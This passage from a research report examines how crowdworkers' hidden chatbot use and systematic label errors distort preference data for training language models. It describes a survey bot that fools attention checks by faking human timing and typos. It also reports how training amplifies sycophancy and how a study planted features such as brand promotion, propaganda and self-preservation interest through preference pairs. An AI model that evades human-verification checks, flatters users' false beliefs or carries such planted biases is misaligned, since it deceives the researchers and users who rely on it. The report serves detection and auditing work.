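The same group then tested whether researchers could prevent this (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They first gave the summary task to 168 people on Prolific without mentioning language models. They estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were synthetic, depending on how they combined the classifier's probabilities. The estimate from GPTZero was 28.5%. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries by people who had copied text and 9% of those by people who hadn't.

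Three weeks later, the researchers divided 720 people at random into nine groups. Some people got no instruction about models, some were asked to use their own words, and the rest were told not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would monitor this. Within each of these conditions, a third saw an ordinary page, a third saw the abstract as an image, and a third couldn't copy or paste.

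The researchers measured model use in three ways. They ran the classifier, and they asked people afterward whether they had used AI, promising that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. They also looked for strong signs of AI use, such as finishing faster than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80, or pasting in the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied text. The table shows five of the nine groups.

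| Condition | Classifier's estimate | Admitted using AI | Strong signs of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, ordinary page | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Told not to use AI, ordinary page | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| No instruction, copying and pasting blocked | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Told not to use AI, abstract shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Told not to use AI, copying and pasting blocked | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

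Telling people not to use AI and making it inconvenient to use cut the classifier's estimate of model use by almost half, but some people still used models. Just asking people to use their own words had little effect. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

On the ordinary page, the instruction reduced admissions much more than it reduced the classifier's estimate, so some people probably used a model anyway and then denied it. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 people who showed strong signs of AI use admitted to it. Prevention can also interfere with detection. In the last row's group, 9.1% admitted to using AI but nobody showed strong signs of it, because they couldn't paste and so left no traces of pasting.

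Prevention may also lower the quality of the work. The researchers measured quality by the share of an abstract's essential keywords that a summary kept, which was 40.1% for synthetic summaries and 31.2% for human ones. Among the summaries that the classifier labeled human, those by people who had been told not to use AI kept 6.2% fewer keywords. This doesn't necessarily mean that the instruction made anyone write worse. People who would otherwise have used a model may have written their own summaries, and they may have been weaker writers.

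Synthetic summaries of the same abstract were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of shared text, compared with 27.1% for human summaries.

### What later surveys found

These experiments are more than three years old, and models and habits have changed since. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants said they used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers surveyed around 800 people from Prolific, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The true share may be higher, since most of the people who showed strong signs of AI use in the 2023 experiment denied it.

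*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them may have been moving their own text between windows.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that collected about 4,800 survey responses through 12 companies. Fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written. A 13th company supplied 400 responses, and around 16% of those were suspect. That is about 64 responses, more than from the other 12 companies combined, so the choice of supplier can matter a great deal. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which gives it a commercial interest in the result.

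The 34% and the 1% measure different things. Someone who uses a chatbot for one survey in fifty counts toward the 34%, even though she completes the other 49 herself. Neither figure covers the contractors whom AI developers hire to compare responses. Contractors paid by the hour, like those on OpenAI's summary project, gain less from finishing quickly than crowdworkers paid per task, but they can still use a model to save effort.

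### Programs that answer by themselves

A program may be able to do the task without a person involved. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini model. One part extracts the questions from the page. The other gives the model a record of its earlier answers and an invented identity with an age, income, education and home state. The program then pauses for a realistic reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and types its answers one key at a time, making and correcting typos.

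The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to fit its invented identity, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who hadn't finished high school. A dishonest labeler could use the same technique to avoid a suspiciously high score on gold questions.

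Westwood tested the program on surveys, but a preference comparison also involves reading a page, choosing an option and clicking on it. His experiments show what such a program can do, but he acknowledges that nobody has a precise measure of how many people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat different risks as if they were the same. One of the reply's writers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

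The crowdwork platform Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked". An ID check can confirm that a real person opened the account, but not that the same person chose the answers. Prolific also has a detector that looks for responses a chatbot may have completed. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that most research platforms do little to verify that participants are human.

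### Why a click leaves less trace than a paragraph

Language model use is harder to detect in a preference label than in a written summary. In 2023, ChatGPT's word choices were regular enough for a classifier to recognize in a 100-word summary. A preference label records only one choice between two responses, and if a person and a model would choose the same response, their labels are identical.

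Developers can still look at how the labeler worked, including how long each label took. Reading a 100-word prompt and two 300-word responses at 400 words a minute takes 105 seconds. A labeler who answers after 20 seconds didn't read everything, but she may have skimmed instead of asking a model. Someone who pastes the item into a chatbot and waits for the reply may take as long as a careful reader.

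Copying an item's text is suspicious because a labeler rarely needs to copy anything to choose. But by late 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had already noted tools that read images or worked on selected text without pasting. Software like Westwood's can also imitate normal timing and keystrokes.

Asking labelers for a written reason gives developers more text to examine. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes this as the best practice until recently, because simple bots could answer multiple-choice questions but not explain their answers. Language models can do both, so checking that the reason matches the choice, as *PrivacyAlign* does, won't detect a model that supplied both. Signs that a model wrote the reason don't prove that it made the choice, because a labeler who isn't confident in her written English may choose for herself and ask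 a chatbot only to phrase the reason.

With enough labels from one person, developers can compare her choices with a model's. Suppose each item has one right response and the model is 80% accurate. The table shows how often different labelers would agree with the model if their errors were independent of its errors.

| Labeler | Same choice as the model, all items | Same choice as the model, items it gets wrong |
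|---|---|---|
| Works alone, 80% accurate | 68% | 20% |
| Works alone, never wrong | 80% | 0% |
| Copies the model on 40% of items, otherwise 80% accurate | 81% | 52% |
| Copies the model on every item | 100% | 100% |

A labeler's overall rate of agreement with a model is enough to identify someone who always copies it, but not to distinguish an occasional copier from an excellent labeler. Agreement with the model's mistakes is much stronger evidence of copying. A developer could mix in 20 gold questions that a popular model gets wrong and investigate anyone who gives the model's answer to at least eight. This would catch about 90% of labelers who copy 40% of the time, and falsely flag about 3% of those who work alone and are 80% accurate.

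In practice the test would be less reliable. People often get the same questions wrong that a model gets wrong, so more of the honest labelers would fail. Labelers may use a different model from the one the developer tested, and a new version may no longer make the old mistakes.

### Whether model labels stand out in a group

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), He, Leng and colleagues tested whether a model could take a person's place in a group of labelers without changing how much the group agreed. They replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and recalculated the group's agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. They then tested whether the average change was smaller than a margin based on the normal difference between two groups of people.

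| Task | People only | One person replaced by the model | One person replaced by random labels | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating films | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.025 |
| Judging whether political statements are true | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The model passed the test on films but failed it on political statements. He and colleagues conclude that models substitute for people better on matters of preference than on fact-checking. That would make copied preference labels harder to detect, but the evidence is weak. The model hardly changed alpha on the political statements, and the failure means only that the results were too variable to establish equivalence. Random labels didn't change alpha much there either, because they replaced only one of the 43 people, so the test is unlikely to detect one person's copied labels.

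The model avoided rating the political statements "true" or "false" and stayed close to the middle of the scale. A labeler who hardly ever expresses a strong preference might be using a model, although some cautious people also label that way.

Low agreement with experts isn't a reliable sign that a crowdworker used a language model. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for their 165 crowdworkers and used several checks for bots. Recent models agreed with the three doctoral students more than these crowdworkers did. On the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha with the students between 0.47 and 0.64. A project that keeps the labelers who best match its experts could therefore favor people who copy a good model's answers.

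### How copying raises agreement

Developers may take higher agreement as a sign of better work, but copying can produce it too. Suppose people and the model are each 80% accurate on items with two responses, and their errors are independent. Two labelers who work alone agree 68% of the time. If a share s of labelers copy the same model, a random pair both copy it with probability s², and those two always agree. All other pairs still agree 68% of the time, so:

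agreement = s² + 0.68(1 − s²)

When 40% of labelers copy the same language model's answers, two labelers agree about 73% of the time (0.16 + 0.68 × 0.84). Kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.46, although each label is still 80% accurate on average. An analyst who assumed independent errors would estimate the labelers' accuracy at 84%.

| Labelers who copy the model | Accuracy of one label | Agreement | Accuracy implied by independent errors | Accuracy of a majority of three |
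|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 40% | 80% | 73% | 84% | 86.2% |
| 70% | 80% | 84% | 91% | 82.1% |
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

As more labelers copy a language model's answers, agreement rises and the majority vote becomes less accurate. When two of the three labels come from the same model, the third labeler can't outvote the model's mistakes. These figures are calculated as if copiers always get the same answer. People who use different models or word their prompts differently will agree less often, so the effect would be smaller.

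### Less accurate labels and less independent ones

Copying answers from a language model lowers the accuracy of the labels if the model is less accurate than the workers who copy it. Suppose workers are 80% accurate on their own and copy 40% of their labels. Average accuracy would fall to 76% if the model were 70% accurate, and rise to 84% if it were 90% accurate.

Copying a model's answers also removes independent human judgment, which is a harm even when the model is better than the labelers. Developers who compare a model with human labels want to know whether people agree with it. In the example where everyone is 80% accurate, the model would match 68% of labels from people working alone. If 40% of the labelers copied it, it would match 81% even though it had not improved. On questions of taste, a copied label also doesn't record the labeler's own preference, even if she would have made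 the same choice.

Developers can get the benefit of a good model without this problem by using it openly. Suppose the model is 90% accurate and people are 80% accurate. If 40% of workers secretly copy the model and three workers label each item, the majority is right 91.1% of the time. If the developer instead combines the model's label with those of two people working alone, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, and the developer pays one fewer person per item.

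### When a model's help makes labels better

Evidence suggests that adding a model can improve crowdsourced labels. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 415 Mechanical Turk workers sorted 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding. The researchers collected 20 labels for each piece on each of two versions of the labeling page, removed workers who did badly, and tried eight ways of combining the labels. They used a biomedical expert's labels as the reference standard.

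| Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, simple majority vote | 44.2% and 47.7%, depending on the page |
| Crowdworkers, best method | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Computer science doctoral student | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 combined with crowdworkers, best method | 87.5% |

The best combination beat GPT-4 alone because crowdworkers and GPT-4 made different mistakes. Crowdworkers were better at recognizing findings, and GPT-4 was better at everything else. However, only two of the 16 combinations of page and method beat GPT-4 alone, and adding more crowdworkers usually lowered accuracy.

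GPT-4 was an additional labeler in this experiment, so the result supports using a model openly but not copying from one. If the crowdworkers had copied GPT-4, they would have repeated its mistakes on the findings, and combining the labels would have gained nothing. Most workers evidently didn't copy it, since their own labels were only 20% to 30% accurate. The researchers collected these labels in August and September 2023, about three months after the summary study on the same platform. This is weak evidence that workers used capable models less when the task needed only clicks, but the two studies recruited their workers differently.

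Showing labelers a model's suggestions has a different effect from adding the model's label to theirs. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations about topics such as decisions to get vaccinated. Some worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, either as text or already highlighted on the page. Five people labeled each excerpt, and the researchers kept the themes that at least three of the five chose.

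For excerpts about health in New York, the overlap between GPT-4's themes and those chosen by the majority was 40% when people worked alone and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. People with suggestions felt more confident. They didn't work faster, but they also had to answer an extra question about each set of suggestions.

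The suggestions changed what a reader would learn from the data. When people worked alone, the majority found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority found 19. The people with suggestions may have noticed a theme the others missed, or they may have accepted one that wasn't there. The experiment can't show which, because it had no reference standard apart from the labels.

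Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every theme in the reference labels and adds no others. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its average score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who wants to help labelers and still measure the model fairly could ask each person to choose before showing the suggestion, and save both answers.

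## How wrong labels change the trained model

Whether a dataset with 80% correct labels is accurate enough depends mostly on whether the errors cancel out. Random errors make a preference look weaker than it is, but errors that go in the same direction on one kind of item can reverse the preference for those items.

### Random errors

Suppose a share p of careful labels would favor response A over response B, and each label has a probability e of coming out reversed, perhaps because the labeler clicked on the wrong side. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then:

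q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Rearranging this gives:

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Reversing a fraction e of labels at random multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2e, so A stays ahead as long as e is below one half. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models a labeler who answers some items at random. Half of her guesses match the careful answer, so guessing on 40% of items has the same effect as reversing 20% of labels.

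The table shows what happens when 80% of careful labels would favor A. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the recorded share into the score gap. The last column gives roughly how many labels are needed to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of A's lead.

| Labels reversed | Recorded labels that favor A | Score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 7 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 13 |
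| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 26 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 260 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 1,060 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A reward model can average out mistakes across similar comparisons, so a dataset with one label per comparison can produce a useful reward model even if many of its labels are wrong. Developers can make up for random errors with more data, although at a 40% error rate they need almost 40 times as much.

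### Errors that lean one way

More data doesn't help if most of the labels on a recognizable class of items are wrong. Suppose labelers are 60% accurate on difficult arithmetic, but only 40% accurate when the false response is the more confident one. If their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that most labels favor the right response changes as follows:

| Labels on that class | Difficult arithmetic | Confident false answers |
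|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The reward model might still learn the right order for confident false answers by luck if it has only a few labels, but with a thousand it will almost certainly learn the wrong one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stress could bias preference labels even when each labeler's state is independent of everyone else's. If stress shifts some judgments one way and some the other, the effects average out, but if it mostly pushes judgments in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift. They have no data on whether stress actually shifts preference labels.

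A dataset with fewer errors can be worse to train on. Suppose one dataset has random errors on 30% of its labels. In another, labelers are wrong on 60% of the confident false answers, which make up 5% of the items, and on a random 10% of everything else. The second dataset's overall error rate is 12.5%. But with enough labels, a reward model trained on the first can learn to rank all the answers correctly, while one trained on the second will learn to prefer confident false answers.

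### How training magnifies a lean

Wrong labels on even five percent of items change how often the language model produces confident false answers. Under the training objective described earlier, the best possible model multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose the model originally gives a confident false answer 5% of the time and a true answer otherwise. If 60% of labels favor the false answers, the reward model scores false answers about 0.41 points higher than true ones. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of false answers by about 58, which raises their share from 5% to 75%. If 60% of the labels had favored the true answers instead, the share of false answers would have fallen to about 0.1%.

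Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study pairs of responses in which one agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers the agreeing response. They prove that if the average is positive and the reward model fits the labelers' preferences exactly, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average, and light training makes the language model agree more. With heavier training, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can make the model agree more even if the average is negative.

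The average log-odds of labelers choosing agreement over correction depends on how strong the preferences are as well as how many pairs lean each way. If labelers choose agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs but only 5% of the time on a tenth, the average is about −0.11. The reward model then scores correction higher overall, even though labelers chose agreement more often on nine of the ten pairs.

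Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by generating, for each prompt, 64 responses that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write N responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a procedure called *best-of-N*. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the second half of their argument, that training shifts a model toward the responses the reward model favors. The experiment didn't examine the labels, so it doesn't show that labelers caused the reward models to favor agreement.

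### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how random label errors affect a trained model. They treated the scores of a large reward model as ground truth, used it to label pairs of responses, and made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. Then they trained a smaller language model on the labels with DPO and counted how often its responses beat those of the same model before DPO. They did this for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue.

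Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The formula for random errors suggests a similar pattern, since going from 10% to 20% error leaves three quarters of the lead, while going from 40% to 50% leaves none. Training still improved the model at 45% error, with a win rate above 50%, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

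Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: reversing labels at random, making errors more common on close pairs, and adding random amounts to the scores before comparing them. All three did about the same harm, and the researchers conclude that the rate of error matters rather than the type. I wouldn't extend that conclusion to the errors described in earlier sections, because the experiment didn't test systematic errors, which favor a recognizable feature such as length or confidence.

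They also write that 20% to 40% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. Some of that noise is probably ordinary disagreement. Their lowest figure for human labels, 19%, is how often experts in the MT-bench study disagreed with one another when ties were excluded.

### Whether to drop the weakest labels

Removing doubtful labels didn't improve the reward model in OpenAI's 2020 project. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the workers who agreed with them least. They also tried leaving out labels given with so little confidence that fewer than 80% were expected to match the researchers' own labels.

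A rough calculation suggests why. If all labels count equally, a weak label adds about as much random variation as a strong one but less information about which response is better. It is still worth adding if its accuracy exceeds 50% by more than about half the average margin. Labels in the 2020 project matched the researchers' 73% of the time on average, a margin of 23 points, so the break-even accuracy would be around 62%. Even the least proficient labelers matched the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. The calculation assumes that the researchers' choices are correct and that all comparisons are alike, so it only explains why the result is unsurprising.

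Gao and colleagues had more success with filtering, keeping only the pairs whose two scores differed enough for the Bradley-Terry formula to give a probability above a threshold. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the pairs but improved the trained model when errors were concentrated on close pairs or came from random changes to the scores. It didn't help when errors were equally common on all pairs, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. However, the filter used the same reward model that defined the right answers, and developers have no such model for real preferences.

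Filtering can also remove the comparisons that teach fine distinctions. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. All 22 people chose the same summary in one pair, and the vote on another pair was 11 to 11. The researchers made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each, trained a reward model on each set, and compared the models' scores for news summaries with experts' ratings. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the model and the experts ranked the summaries identically.

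| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The set with a spread of agreement levels also produced the reward model that best predicted labels on other Reddit summaries, and the lowest-agreement set produced the worst. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that developers shouldn't simply maximize agreement. That seems right for coherence and relevance, but the highest-agreement set did best on factual consistency, which would matter most to someone auditing factual errors. The individual figures may not be very stable. The researchers note that the random and spread sets had similar distributions of agreement, yet they scored 0.69 and 0.35 on consistency.

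### Training methods that allow for errors

Developers can also keep every label and change the penalty used in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does this for a known error rate e:

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example with a two-point score gap, correcting for a 20% error rate changes the penalty from 0.13 to −0.54 for a label that agrees with the scores, and from 2.13 to 2.80 for one that contradicts them. If the label that agrees is correct, it appears 80% of the time, so the corrected penalties average 0.13, the same as with error-free labels.

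The correction works only if the error rate is known and the same for every item. On a class where labelers are 40% accurate, a developer who assumes 20% random error will estimate the true share favoring the right response as (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 33%, which is even lower than the uncorrected 40% and so makes the mistake worse. The guide suggests that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real labeling, but several measured rates for hard factual pairs and code were higher.

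*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) criticizes existing methods for mostly assuming uniform error rates, even though complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement in the labels. It calls learning from such labels an open challenge. Similar concerns apply to training on problems with checkable answers, where *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests real annotation errors separately from random wrong answers because real errors are often systematic.

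If developers know which feature misleads a reward model, they can add training examples that count against that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was rejected. The share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the majority of three people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method therefore fixed only part of the problem, and it can't address a feature that nobody has thought of.

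### Correct labels with a harmful side effect

A model can learn something harmful even if every label is right. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrate this with a language model whose good responses share an irrelevant feature. They trained it so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its responses were helpful and mentioned "AI", while the others were poor and didn't. They then ran the usual procedure:

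1. The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts.
2. GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.
3. In 41.2% of pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI". The reverse happened in 0.1%.
4. A reward model trained on these pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs that were otherwise similar.
5. Further training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

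When two responses differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79% of the time. People who labeled the pairs for quality produced nearly the same imbalance as GPT-4.1 (36.1% against 1.3%). The labels recorded which response was better but not why, so the reward model rewarded both quality and the word "AI".

The researchers produced similar results with brand promotion, political propaganda and a model's interest in self-preservation. Mixing 5% of such pairs into ordinary preference data was enough to cause the effect under best-of-N selection. Two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features held the share of responses mentioning "AI" to 59% and 67%, but the models trained with them had win rates of only 64% and 70%. The win rate was over 90% with a third design, which didn't limit the word.

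Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the word "AI", and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training. When they used the same preference data to train two models that lacked this link, mentions of the word rose much less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

### What to report beside an error rate

An auditor can't distinguish between these cases from an overall error rate alone. Suppose an auditor checks 400 factual pairs from each of two datasets. In each sample, the true response is worded more confidently in 320 pairs, and the false response is worded more confidently in the other 80.

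| | True response more confident | False response more confident | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 84% accurate | 84% accurate | 84% accurate |
| Second dataset | 95% accurate | 40% accurate | 84% accurate |

The first dataset needs more labels, unless it is already large, while the second needs different labels on confident false answers. An auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for each kind of item. Within each kind, the auditor should also separate pairs where a feature such as confidence, length or agreement with the user favors the right response from pairs where it favors the wrong one. It takes about 100 pairs to distinguish 40% accuracy from 50%, so the auditor will usually have to seek out the rarer pairs.

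The auditor can look for features a model could learn from the labels, even where nobody knows the right answer. The method is to take pairs in which only one response has the feature and count how often labelers chose that response. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the response with a list was chosen 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4%. In the data from Hahm and colleagues, the response mentioning "AI" was chosen more than 99% of the time, so this count would have exposed a problem that an accuracy check would miss.

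An imbalance in the labels is a reason to investigate but not necessarily an error, since a list may be the clearer answer. The auditor can check by showing people two versions of a response that differ only in the feature. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the reward models disagreed with people about 15% of the time on lists and more than half the time on jargon, even though the imbalance in the labels was much smaller for jargon. The size of the imbalance was therefore a poor guide to which feature would mislead the reward model, so an auditor would need to test the trained reward model as well as the labels.
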